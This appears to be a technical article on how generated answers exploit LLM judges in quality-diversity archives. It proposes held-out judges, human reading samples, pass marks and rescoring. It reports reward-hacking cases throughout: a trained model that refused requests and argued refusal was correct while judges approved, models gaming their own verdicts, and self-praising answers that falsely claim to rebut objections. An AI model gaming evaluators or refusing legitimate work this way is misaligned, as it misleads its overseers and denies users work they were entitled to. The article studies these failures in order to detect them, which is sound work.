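*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on divisive questions, including moral dilemmas and political controversies. The models often called a question debatable when answering it themselves, but they were more likely to favour one side when judging answers written for each side, even though they could declare a tie. This does not prove a bias against the other position, because the judges also responded to the reasoning and presentation. GPT-4o was extremely neutral as a judge when it compared one-word answers instead of full arguments.

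Comparing answers within a cell helps to separate the two causes. In the first example, D and E gave the elite 0.79 and 0.78, so they do not mark down every answer in favour of compulsory voting. Their low scores for the challenger must have another cause, such as the false claim or a more forceful tone. If a judge scores a whole cell low, it is more likely to be marking down the stance, although the answers may really be worse.

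#### How the lowest score can remove a good answer

Suppose that three judges score two honest answers in the "strongly for" cell. One gives a reason and replies to the objection about freedom, while the other gives only the reason. Judge C gives low scores to everything in this cell (all numbers are invented):

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average in this cell | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | |
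| Reason and reply | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reason only | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The lowest-score rule keeps the weaker answer. C gives both answers their lowest score, so a 0.02 difference between C's two scores outweighs the clear preference of A and B. If the archive also required a score of at least 0.60 for entry, the cell would stay empty, and a reader might conclude that there was no good case for the position.

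The mean does not have this problem. If C subtracts the same amount from every answer's score in a cell, the gaps between the answers' mean scores stay the same. A penalty for disagreement is riskier if the judges disagree most about forceful answers, because a blander answer could then win the cell.

Requiring judges to agree also lets any one of them exclude an answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used two judges to label 27,828 answers on political topics and left disputed answers out of its analysis of stance. The judges agreed on 93.9% of labels overall but only 88.6% on climate change, where they often differed over whether stating the scientific consensus counts as taking a position. In an archive, the same rule would remove more answers on some topics than on others, regardless of their quality.

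#### Standardising scores by stance

One remedy is to compare each score with what the same judge usually gives to answers of that stance:

standardised score = (score − judge's average for the stance) / judge's standard deviation for the stance

If all three standard deviations are 0.05, the answer with the reply gets +2.0, +1.6 and 0.0 from the three judges. The other answer gets −0.4, 0.0 and +0.4. The lowest values are now 0.0 and −0.4, so the better answer, the one with the reply, wins.

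Eisenstein and colleagues faced a related problem. Reward models trained on comparisons can each have a different zero point for the same prompt. They note that this makes the median and the lowest score across models meaningless, so they changed the training to bring the zero points together.

The averages should come from a fixed sample of ordinary answers, since averages taken from the archive would rise as the search went on. If a judge gives nearly everything 0.99, dividing by the tiny standard deviation of its scores would magnify meaningless differences. Standardised scores can't show whether one side has better arguments, because standardising gives every stance the same average. If most answers in the sample for one stance share an exploit, the average hides the advantage the exploit gives them.

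The method also depends on correct stance labels, which can be hard to get. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.626 between the average stance rating from three AI judges and human ratings of 100 responses. The researchers had deliberately picked the condition in which the AI judges agreed least. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, the two judges' stance scores had a correlation of 0.923 overall but only 0.400 on gun control.

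A panel of judges with different political leanings can still rate a balanced answer as leaning to one side. *PoliticsBench* (2026) averaged the ratings of three judges, which its own tests had placed on the left, in the centre and on the right. On a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning, the panel gave a left-leaning test answer 50.1, a right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one 15.5. A panel with that tendency could put balanced answers about compulsory voting in the wrong cell, and standardising would then compare them with the wrong group.

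### Cost per candidate

In a QDAIF opinion run, each of the 2,000 candidates needs one call to write it, one to score it and one to sort it, or 6,000 calls in all. Using five quality judges instead of one would raise the total to 14,000. A call to a large judge can cost many times more than a call to a small one.

Adding a second judge helps more than adding any later one. With r = 0.6, it raises the effective number of judges from 1 to 1.25, while the next three together add only 0.22. In Kohli's panel, five judges gave 90% of the effective number that nine gave.

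Under the lowest-score rule, a challenger cannot win once any judge gives it a score no higher than the elite's lowest, so the program can skip the remaining judges without changing the result. Starting with the judge that uses the least compute would save the most if that judge rejects many candidates.

People who train their own reward models can also use a single model with several scoring outputs. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one model with three outputs performed about as well as three separate models. The three outputs share most of the network, so they may also make the same mistakes.

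Small open models are a cheap way to add judges whose errors differ from those of frontier models. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three-judge panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the eleven-judge panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

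## Checking the archive with held-out judges and human readers

A search can exploit any judge that helps to choose the elites, including every member of a panel. A held-out judge scores the elites only after the search has selected them, so its scores can't earn an answer a place in the archive. If the search judge's scores keep rising while the held-out judge's scores fall, the increase probably comes from something other than better answers.

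Even recent archives can lack this check. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) fills an archive with recommendations, such as companies to buy, each with a written reason. In three of its four applications, one model (GPT-5.6 Terra) decides whether a recommendation is new, chooses between similar ones, and supplies the scores that the paper reports as quality. Another company's models write the recommendations, which should keep the judge from favouring its own style, but exploiting any other quirk of the judge would still raise the reported quality. The fourth uses a reader's real ratings of children's books, which don't test the written reasons.

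### Comparing two judges over a run

The check takes four steps:

1. Before the run, choose a held-out judge from a different company than the search judge, and write a new question for it.
2. Save a copy of the archive at intervals, such as every 250 iterations.
3. Have the held-out judge score every elite in each copy, and keep the results out of the search.
4. Compare the two judges' scores, first on average and then cell by cell.

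This takes few extra calls. For an archive of 20 cells, eight copies need at most 160 extra calls, while a run of 2,000 iterations itself needs about 6,000.

Suppose that a run on compulsory voting gives these averages over its five cells (all numbers are invented):

| Iteration | Search judge's mean | Held-out judge's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
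| 2,000 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

The gap of 0.14 at the start means little, because one judge may simply be stricter. What matters is how the gap changes. Up to iteration 1,000 both means rise, so the search was probably finding better answers. After that they move in opposite directions, and the individual cells show where:

| Cell | Search judge, 1,000 to 2,000 | Held-out judge, 1,000 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
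| Strongly against | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Against | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Balanced | 0.91 to 0.98 | 0.71 to 0.38 |
| For | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.74 to 0.75 |
| Strongly for | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.77 to 0.71 |

Nearly all of the fall came from the "balanced" cell, where the search judge's score rose the most. Stopping the whole run at iteration 1,000 would have been a mistake, because three other cells were still improving slightly.

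The scores can't show which judge is right about that cell, because held-out judges also make mistakes, especially on difficult cases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judges used in training, reports that 18 judges had balanced accuracies of 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, where guessing would give 50%. So a person should read the old and new elites side by side. If the old one weighs turnout against the freedom to abstain, and the new one mostly praises its own fairness, the user can put the old one back.

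A falling mean can also be a false alarm. A cell that fills late often starts with a weak elite, which lowers the mean even though no existing answer got worse. Comparing only the cells that were filled in both copies avoids this false alarm.

### Gaps that experiments have measured

The clearest measurements come from reinforcement learning. In experiments on medical and scientific rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel of three frontier models only for evaluation. When the weak judge was used for training, the panel's scores peaked partway through and then levelled off or fell. The weak judge's own scores peaked at or near the end, so someone watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop earlier.

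Results on HealthBench, an outside test, agreed with the panel's. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a single strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the standard. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained writing models on those judges' scores. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, most of the writing models eventually got the maximum of 9 from them, while GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the same models began to fall. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

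The largest of these judges had agreed closely with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the search can lead to answers unlike any in that test, so testing a judge before the search doesn't replace checking the elites afterwards.

Selection without training is closer to what happens in an archive. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. Hidden tests showed which programs worked. With one program per problem, the share that the judge accepted was 0.20 higher than the share that passed the tests. When the judge picked the best of 16, the gap grew to 0.588, while the share that passed rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. With a judge model nearly five times larger, the gap at 16 was still 0.378.

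### Exploits that both judges miss

Liu and colleagues also tried small judges that reasoned before giving a score. This time, GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose along with the training judges' scores, so the training appeared to have worked. But in the 100 answers that the researchers read from one of the trained models, it consistently declined the request and argued that declining was correct. GPT-OSS-120B continued to approve such answers even after the researchers rewrote its prompt to warn against this pattern.

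The small reasoning judges had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, which probably helped hide the exploit. When Liu and colleagues skipped that step, GPT-OSS-120B's scores exposed the problem again. But the exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the small judges. On a separate benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the exploiting model's creative writing to a standard competitor's about 90% of the time.

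Zhou found that outside judges can even become more approving as a model learns to exploit its own judge. A model trained on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Other judges then marked the same answers:

| Judge with no part in the training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
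|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |

Scores from any of these judges would have indicated progress. The experiment was an extreme case because the answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. When the models could reason, 76% to 88% of their answers were correct before training, and the gap was much smaller, at 0.09 to 0.13. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, but nobody can calculate such a limit for essays on compulsory voting.

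A quirk shared by both judges can hide much of the search judge's error. In the model of one cell, suppose that the two judges' errors have the same spread and a correlation of r. Selection acts on the search judge's errors, so on average the held-out judge overrates the elite by r times as much as the search judge does. With 100 candidates and an error standard deviation of 1, the search judge overrates the elite by 1.77 on average. If r is 0.6, the held-out judge overrates it by 1.06, so the gap between their scores is 0.71, or 40% of the search judge's error.

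Changing the question given to a judge can matter as much as changing the model. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reversed its preference between the trained and untrained models when it judged without the rubric. A held-out judge for the voting archive could therefore rate how much an undecided voter would learn from the text, instead of how clearly it argues, which the search judge already rates.

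A model can also look for exploits without giving scores. Wang and colleagues ran experiments in which they planted biases in a judge, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent flagged all six exploited runs without seeing the judge. In an archive, such an agent could compare early and late elites and list the phrases or habits that had become more common.

### When a held-out judge stops being held out

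A held-out judge becomes part of the selection when someone repeatedly uses its scores to make choices. Suppose a user runs the search 20 times and keeps the run with the highest held-out mean. If the runs are equally good and their held-out means vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner's mean will be about 0.037 too high on average. This is the winner's curse again, applied to whole runs instead of answers. Choosing a stopping point by the held-out score or rewriting the search judge's prompt until its scores agree with the held-out judge's has the same effect.

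*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. Researchers adjusted a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 software projects. On the full set of 54 projects, which included those 15, the same prompt agreed with people on only 51.9%, so agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

A second judge is useful for choosing runs and stopping points, but users then need a third judge, or a set of human ratings, that they consult only once, at the end. They still need this if they add the second judge to the search. When Zhou trained a model to satisfy three judges at once, a larger judge outside the training accepted 85% of its wrong answers, up from 56%.

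### Choosing texts for people to read

People can notice a useless answer that every judge approves, as Liu and colleagues did. For a single archive with 20 cells, they can simply read every elite. Sampling becomes necessary when there are hundreds. Suppose that the voting archive has ten cells and that 20 separate runs fill it, giving 200 elites. A reading list of 60 texts could contain:

| Texts | Number | Purpose |
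|---|---|---|
| Three randomly chosen elites from each cell | 30 | Estimate average quality and cover every position |
| Other elites with the highest fitness | 10 | Look for exploits where they are most likely |
| Answers that lost to an elite | 10 | Check whether readers also prefer the winners |
| Answers written by people | 10 | Give readers a standard for comparison |

The sample includes extra high-scoring elites because the texts with the highest fitness in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* got some of the lowest human ratings. Readers should see all 60 texts in random order, without scores or sources. The human answers should be about as long as the others and have the same layout, or readers may recognise them. To test the diversity judge, readers can also say which position each text takes before they rate it.

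#### How many elites to read

If a share p of the elites are exploits, the chance that n random elites include at least one is:

chance of finding an exploit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10%, readers have a 96% chance of finding at least one exploit in a sample of 30, assuming they recognise every exploit they see. If they recognise only 70% of them, the chance falls to 89%.

An archive can contain exploits even if a random sample of its elites contains none. If 5% of the elites were exploits, a random sample of 60 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Finding none in 60 therefore gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of exploits, at 95% confidence. Finding none in 30 gives a limit of nearly 10%.

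The average rating can look good even if one cell contains only exploits. Suppose readers give an average of 4.1 out of 5 to the elites in nine of the ten cells, but 1.5 to those in the "balanced" cell, because all 20 runs filled it with the same evasive formula. The overall average is still 3.84, even though the archive has no usable answer for someone who wants a balanced one.

Taking three random elites from each cell ensures that readers see every cell. If only half of a cell's 20 elites were exploits, a sample of three would miss them all about one time in ten. When even one of the three looks like an exploit, the other 17 are worth reading.

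#### How many readers per text

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured how consistent people's preference ratings were. Averages over three or four readers were moderately reliable, but for text even nine readers fell slightly short of the threshold for good reliability. A user therefore needs several readers to decide whether to remove a particular elite.

For the archive's average, it is better to spread the same effort over more texts. If texts and readers each vary with a standard deviation of 1, then k independent readers on each of n texts give:

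standard error of the average = √((1 + 1/k) / n)

With 120 ratings, having one reader rate each of 120 texts gives a standard error of 0.13, compared with 0.20 when four readers rate each of 30 texts.

### Correcting the judge's average

A small set of human ratings can also correct the judge's average for the whole archive:

corrected mean = judge's mean over all elites + mean of (human rating − judge's score) over the sample

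To compare the two scales, subtract 1 from each human rating and divide by 4, so that ratings from 1 to 5 run from 0 to 1. Suppose that the 200 voting elites give these results:

| Texts | Judge's mean | Readers' mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 elites | 0.96 | unknown |
| The 30 elites chosen at random within cells | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The mean difference in the sample is 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25, so the corrected mean is 0.96 − 0.25 = 0.71, or 3.84 on the original scale. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.25/√30, or about 0.046, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.62 to 0.80, well below the judge's own average of 0.96.

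Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no judgments this estimate is right on average, however small the sample. A small sample still gives a wide interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software for such corrections. The software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

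The ten extra high-scoring elites must be left out of this calculation or given less weight, because they overrepresent the worst part of the archive. Suppose the judge gives them 0.99 on average and readers give them 0.39. Pooling all 40 texts equally would then move the mean difference from −0.25 to −0.34 and the corrected mean from 0.71 to 0.62, which is too low.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the standard correction fails when the rated sample contains a different share of good answers from the whole. They recommend another formula for yes-or-no judgments:

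corrected share of good answers = (A + R − 1) / (G + R − 1)

A is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, G is the share of good answers that it accepts, and R is the share of bad answers that it rejects. Human labels supply G and R. The formula still works if the share of good answers differs between the sample and the archive, as long as G and R are the same in both.

That condition is a problem if the labels come from ordinary answers collected before the search. A judge might reject 70% of ordinary bad answers, but bad answers become elites because it fails to reject them. Either correction therefore needs ratings of elites from the archive.

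#### When the judge adds little

If people have already rated 30 elites, the average rating of 0.70 is a fair estimate without the judge's scores. Correction improves on that estimate only as far as the judge's scores track the human ratings. Arawjo's simulations suggest that the judge is worth including when the squared correlation between its scores and the ratings is at least 0.4, and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. Many archives could fall below 0.2, since the order of scores near the top of an archive may be mostly error.

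Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for votes on pairs of chatbot answers. All seven judges they tested were too inaccurate for corrected scores to give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones, and getting an interval narrower than 0.1 takes about 200 human labels.

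The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo found that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false findings, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". If a judge agrees closely with readers but slightly favours answers that support compulsory voting, then with enough texts that preference will look like firm evidence that one side has better arguments.

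### Readers' own biases

Human ratings can correct a judge only where people don't share its bias. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, that they prefer answers that agree with them, and that human and model judges share several biases. Both the judge and the readers may therefore score a confident, padded elite too highly, and the correction won't remove the error they share.

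Length can strongly affect which answer people prefer. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people usually preferred the better of two answers. The researchers then regenerated the weaker answer in 300 comparisons to reverse which one was longer, and asked people to judge again. They estimated that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with length. For example, if people had originally chosen the better answer 80% of the time, about 20 of the 30 points above chance would be associated with length. Comparing texts of similar length reduces this problem, as does asking readers to list a text's separate reasons before they rate it.

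#### Readers who take a side

On contested questions, readers' ratings also depend on whether they agree with the answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues such as abortion and gun control. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was about 0.75 when an answer took the reader's side and below 0.5 when it took the other side.

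The mix of readers can make one half of an archive look better than the other. Suppose 70% of readers support compulsory voting, and readers give equally good answers an average approval of 0.75 when they agree with them and 0.5 when they disagree. Answers in favour of compulsory voting would then average 0.675, and answers against it would average 0.575. Recording each reader's position and weighting the two sides equally brings both averages to 0.625.

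Average approval of answers that presented both sides differed by less than 5% between opposing groups, and was less than 10% below approval of answers taking the reader's own side. Ratings of the "balanced" cell therefore depend less on who the readers are. But the other cells are meant to hold one-sided answers, and an opponent's low rating is weak evidence of how well such an answer argues its case.

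#### Asking people who hold the view

One remedy is to ask supporters of compulsory voting whether an answer in the "for" cell states their case well, and to ask opponents the same about an answer in the "against" cell. People who hold a view are more likely to know its best arguments and to notice when one is missing. They are therefore well placed to judge whether an answer meets the standard in John Stuart Mill's advice, cited by Stray and colleagues, to engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form".

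Supporters may also be too easily pleased by an answer that praises their side. In Stray and colleagues' study, people rated whether each answer was fair, summarised the issue well and included their own view. All of these ratings correlated strongly with simple approval, so asking supporters whether an answer states their view well could amount to asking whether they like it.

Comparing answers that argue for the same side would partly avoid this. A supporter could read two answers in favour, choose the one they would rather see used in a debate, and name the strongest reason it leaves out. Agreement with the conclusion can't decide the choice, because both answers have the same conclusion. Stray and colleagues showed each person only one answer per issue, so we can't tell from their results how well this would work.

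Opponents can help with narrower questions, such as which of their objections the answer addresses, and they could quote the reply. If an elite includes the claim that it has "answered every objection" but no opponent can find a reply to quote, the claim is probably an exploit, whatever supporters think of the text.

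## Changing the judge's question and the search itself

Readers and held-out judges find exploits after the search has selected them. A user can also try to give exploits less of an advantage during the search by changing the judge's question, the starting texts, the rule for replacing an elite, or the judge itself. People have rated the results of only some of these changes. For the others, the main evidence is an AI judge's score, which exploits can raise.

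### Naming faults in the question

Telling a judge what to avoid may have little effect. The story judge's prompt in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* warned against titles and repeated sentences, but eight of the ten stories that people read from two of the zero-shot runs contained the title of a real book. Seven of these eight had a fitness above 0.98, and their human ratings averaged 2.0.

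The wording of the judge's question may be partly to blame. The judge had to say whether the input "contains a high-quality short story", and a book title followed by a story does contain a story. This could explain the judge's answers on the five texts from one run, but not on the three from the other, which had a title and a list of ingredients but no story.

The judge also had to cover flow, plot, characters, repetition and titles in a single "yes" or "no", so strength in one respect could make up for a fault in another. Asking about each fault separately, and taking the lowest answer as the fitness, would prevent that. Some faults can be caught without a judge, since a few lines of code can reject a text that repeats a sentence or copies a line from the prompt. To catch near-copies, the code could measure overlapping word sequences. Bradley and colleagues used one such measure, ROUGE-L,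 in a comparison method that kept a new text out of the pool of examples if it was too similar to one already there. They did not use it to look for repetition within a text, and they did not compare different wordings of the quality question.

### Adding examples to the judge's prompt

A few-shot prompt shows the judge some solved examples before the text that it has to assess. Bradley and colleagues tried this on stories sorted by genre, and people rated the results:

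| Examples in the prompt | Average human rating | Agreement between people and judge on genre |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 80% |
| Two | 3.10 | 50% |
| Four | 3.93 | 67% |
| Eight | 4.03 | 57% |

The diversity judge's prompt included example stories, each labelled "horror" or "romance", but the quality judge's prompt had no examples. So the experiment doesn't show that examples help a judge recognise good writing, and it is unclear why readers liked the stories better. Different genre labels change which stories compete for a cell, and therefore which ones the model is later prompted to imitate. The gain could also be partly luck, since the averages are consistent with about 30 ratings per row.

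The fall in agreement matters more for the voting archive. If the diversity judge puts a well-written answer in the wrong cell, someone looking for the best case against compulsory voting may find a case for it.

A quality judge would need different examples, such as a plain argument marked "yes" paired with a text that praises itself but gives no argument, marked "no". Nobody has published a test of this in an archive.

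### Comparing two answers directly

QDAIF scores each text separately. It could instead use pairwise comparison, showing the judge the new text and the current elite together and asking which is better. This fits an archive well because every replacement is a choice between two texts.

The best evidence for it comes from Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 different values, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly:

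| Method | Ties | Share of the possible gain over a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 60% | 21% |
| Direct comparison | 4% | 61% |

The possible gain is the gain a perfect judge would achieve. These figures slightly overstate how well both methods work, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The improvement was less reliable when the judge chose among four answers. Landesberg measured success against reference scores that came with the data, not new human ratings. An archive that uses QDAIF's probabilities would probably gain less, because probabilities seldom tie.

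In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite. They took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one a judge had ranked lower to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Across four open-weight judges, the rewriting reversed 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. The experiment measured how easily style sways a judge, but not how often the judge agrees with readers.

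A second experiment helps explain the conflict. Tripathi and colleagues made pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well, and asked the judges to consider only the formatting. When the judges scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. They declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties.

Judges that compare two answers directly nearly always pick a winner. This helps when one answer is better but does harm when the answers differ only in style. Among the pairs in Landesberg's data that tied when scored separately, direct comparison was right 94% of the time when the reference scores were far apart but only 66% when they were close. In an archive, the contenders for a cell become more alike in quality as the search goes on, so direct comparison would probably help early but later give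 confident phrasing and padding more influence. Neither study ran an archive, so nobody has measured how the benefit and the harm compare.

In a direct comparison, the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), a study of software tasks, found that verdicts often changed when the researchers reversed the order. The program can run the comparison in both orders and replace the elite only if the newcomer wins both times, but this requires a second call to the judge.

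The other problem is circular preferences. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that comparisons tend to be more stable than separate scores and closer to human judgment, but that judges can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. With such a judge, a cell could keep replacing its elite without improving, and end with whichever text arrived last.

### Starting from hand-written texts

The best-supported change is to start the search from texts that people wrote. Bradley and colleagues compared seeded and zero-shot starts on three tasks, and readers gave the elites an average rating of 3.90 with seeded starts and 2.23 with zero-shot starts. The judge's QD scores did not clearly differ between the two, so a user who looked only at those scores would have had little reason to write seed texts.

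They also tried a slower way of varying the texts. Instead of drawing three new examples each time, the program remembers which three examples produced a text, replaces one of them, and asks the model to continue the new prompt. Successive prompts therefore share two of their three examples. Readers gave these average ratings:

| Texts | Seeded, usual method | Seeded, slower method | Zero-shot, usual method | Zero-shot, slower method |
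|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Stories sorted by genre | 3.7 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Stories sorted by ending | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Average | 3.90 | 3.80 | 2.23 | 2.80 |

The slower method brought no overall gain with a seeded start. It did raise the average with a zero-shot start, but almost all of that gain came from opinions, and stories sorted by ending got worse. Each single-task figure is based on one run and five texts, so any of these differences could reverse in another run.

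The texts suggest that the results varied so much because the slower method preserves whatever the first successful texts happened to contain. If most of the examples in a prompt stay the same, any fault or good style they share is likely to survive. None of the five opinions from the slower zero-shot run contained the copied introductory line that spoiled the usual run, and readers rated them higher than the opinions from any other QDAIF run. But all five stories from the slower zero-shot run on endings began with the title of the same John le Carré novel.

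Seeds protect the search only for a while, as the seeded opinion runs showed when they grew more repetitive. A compromise between QDAIF and the fixed prompt, which Bradley and colleagues did not try, would be to keep one hand-written text in every prompt and take the other two from the archive.

### Scoring elites more than once

Robotics researchers have long had to deal with lucky scores, because the same robot can walk well in one trial and fall in the next. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) sets out a framework for such cases. A method should estimate true performance from noisy trials, and it may have to choose between solutions that do very well on average and solutions that behave consistently. The *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) includes a version of MAP-Elites that periodically removes elites from the archive and retests them.

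*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies these ideas to text. Its system stores three evaluations for each entry, compares entries by their median fitness, and rescores 10% of the elites each generation.

Suppose a poem that deserves an 8 gets a 9 on one judge call in five. With single scores, 20% of such poems are overrated. With the median of three scores, a poem is overrated only if at least two calls return a 9, which happens 10% of the time. But a cell keeps its highest-scoring poem, which favors overrated ones. If eight such poems compete for a cell, the chance that at least one is overrated is 83% with single scores and still 58% with medians.

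Rescoring the winner removes more of the luck if the program discards the old scores. Three fresh scores would leave 10% of the overrated winners at 9. Adding two fresh scores to the original three would leave 41% at 9, because the original three include the lucky calls that made the poem win. The program also needs to keep a few runners-up in each cell so that one can replace an elite whose score drops.

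We can't tell how much the repeated evaluations helped Guo and colleagues' system, because they never ran it without them. On creative writing, it reached a QD score of 63.3, against 44.8 for QDAIF, but the two systems also differed in several other ways. GPT-4 scored the quality of the writing, and its scores correlated well with 300 human annotations (0.84), but that is weak evidence that the highest scores are accurate.

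Medians and rescoring deal only with luck, not with the judge's lasting quirks.

### A pass mark

A pass mark limits what a text can gain from any exploit. Every text that reaches it counts as equally good, so a fitness of 0.999 has no advantage over 0.95. The first text to pass could keep the cell, or each later text that passes could replace the current one half the time.

The cost is that the search also ignores real improvements above the mark. The earlier model of one cell, with 100 candidates and an error deviation of 0.5, shows both effects. Suppose that one ordinary answer in ten passes, and that the first to pass keeps the cell:

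| Rule | Elite's expected quality, no exploit | Elite's expected quality, one candidate in 50 has the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the highest score | 2.24 | −1.44 |
| Keep the first answer to pass | 1.57 | 0.96 |

As before, answers with the exploit have a quality of −2 and outscore every ordinary answer. If the cell keeps the highest-scoring answer, one such answer is enough to take it. If the cell keeps the first answer to reach the pass mark, the exploit has to arrive before any ordinary answer has passed, which happens about 17% of the time. A user who is confident that the judge has no serious exploits is better off keeping the highest score. Otherwise, the pass mark reduces the risk from exploits but gives up 0.67 in quality here.

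Bradley and colleagues used a pass mark of 0.8 in some of their comparison methods for a different purpose, to decide which texts could serve as examples in later prompts. One of these methods looked only for texts with new traits. Adding the pass mark improved its QD score on stories with two traits, but not on the other tasks, and QDAIF usually still scored higher. Only the judge measured these results. The QD score also counts fitness above 0.8, which a pass mark ignores, so it is a poor test of whether pass marks improve what people read.

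Human ratings are a better guide to where the pass mark should be. In the reading study, average human ratings did not rise with fitness above 0.9, so a pass mark of 0.9 would have lost little or no quality as people rated it. A different judge or question would need its own human ratings.

Any rule for choosing among the texts that pass can also be exploited. If the shortest text wins, for instance, answers will shrink to the minimum the judge accepts. Choosing at random or leaving the choice to a person avoids this.

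### Training the judge on known exploits

Bradley and colleagues suggested using human feedback to train models that detect texts written to fool them, but did not test this. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained two image classifiers on fooling images in 2015, only one became harder to fool.

More recently, Bharadwaj and colleagues had modest success training reward models on matched pairs like those they had used to reveal biases towards length, flattery and vagueness. The models' average disagreement with people's preferences fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the disagreement remained, and they did not run a new search against the corrected models. A search might have found other weaknesses, as it did with the second classifier in 2015.

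For the voting archive, the training pairs could come from a finished run. If an elite falsely claims to have answered every objection, someone can delete the claim and mark the shorter version as better. The training set also needs answers that make the same claim and support it. Without them, the judge may learn to penalise the words "answered every objection" even when the claim is true.

Running the search again from an empty archive, then having people count the exploits in the old and new elites without knowing which set is which, is a better test of the new judge than testing it on the old exploits. The old exploits would mostly show that the judge catches the ones already found.

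### A procedure for the voting archive

These changes can work together, although nobody appears to have tested the combination. For five cells and 2,000 candidates, the procedure below needs at most 11,800 model calls, compared with about 6,000 for an ordinary QDAIF run.

1. Replace "Is this a clear and well-argued reply?" with three questions. Does the text give a reason for its position? Does it explain how the reason supports the position? If it claims to have answered an objection, does it contain the answer?
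2. Try the questions on about 20 texts, half of them honest answers and half deliberate exploits, such as a text that only praises itself. Reword the questions until the judge separates the two groups. Have a program reject repeated sentences and lines copied from the prompt.
3. Ask people who hold each of the five positions to write a short answer. Include one of these in every prompt, together with two texts from the archive.
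4. Set a pass mark of 0.9 on each question, and adjust it if readers' ratings suggest a better value. Let each cell hold up to ten texts that pass all three questions. When a cell is full, a newcomer that passes replaces one of the ten at random.
5. Every 500 iterations, score the stored texts again with three new wordings of each question. Remove any text whose median falls below the pass mark on any question.
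6. At the end, have people who share a cell's position read its ten texts and choose the elite. Ask opponents to check any claim that the text has answered an objection.
7. Add the exploits that readers find to the test texts from step 2, and reword the questions or retrain the judge. Then empty the archive and start again from the hand-written answers, because the old elites would carry their tricks into the new run.
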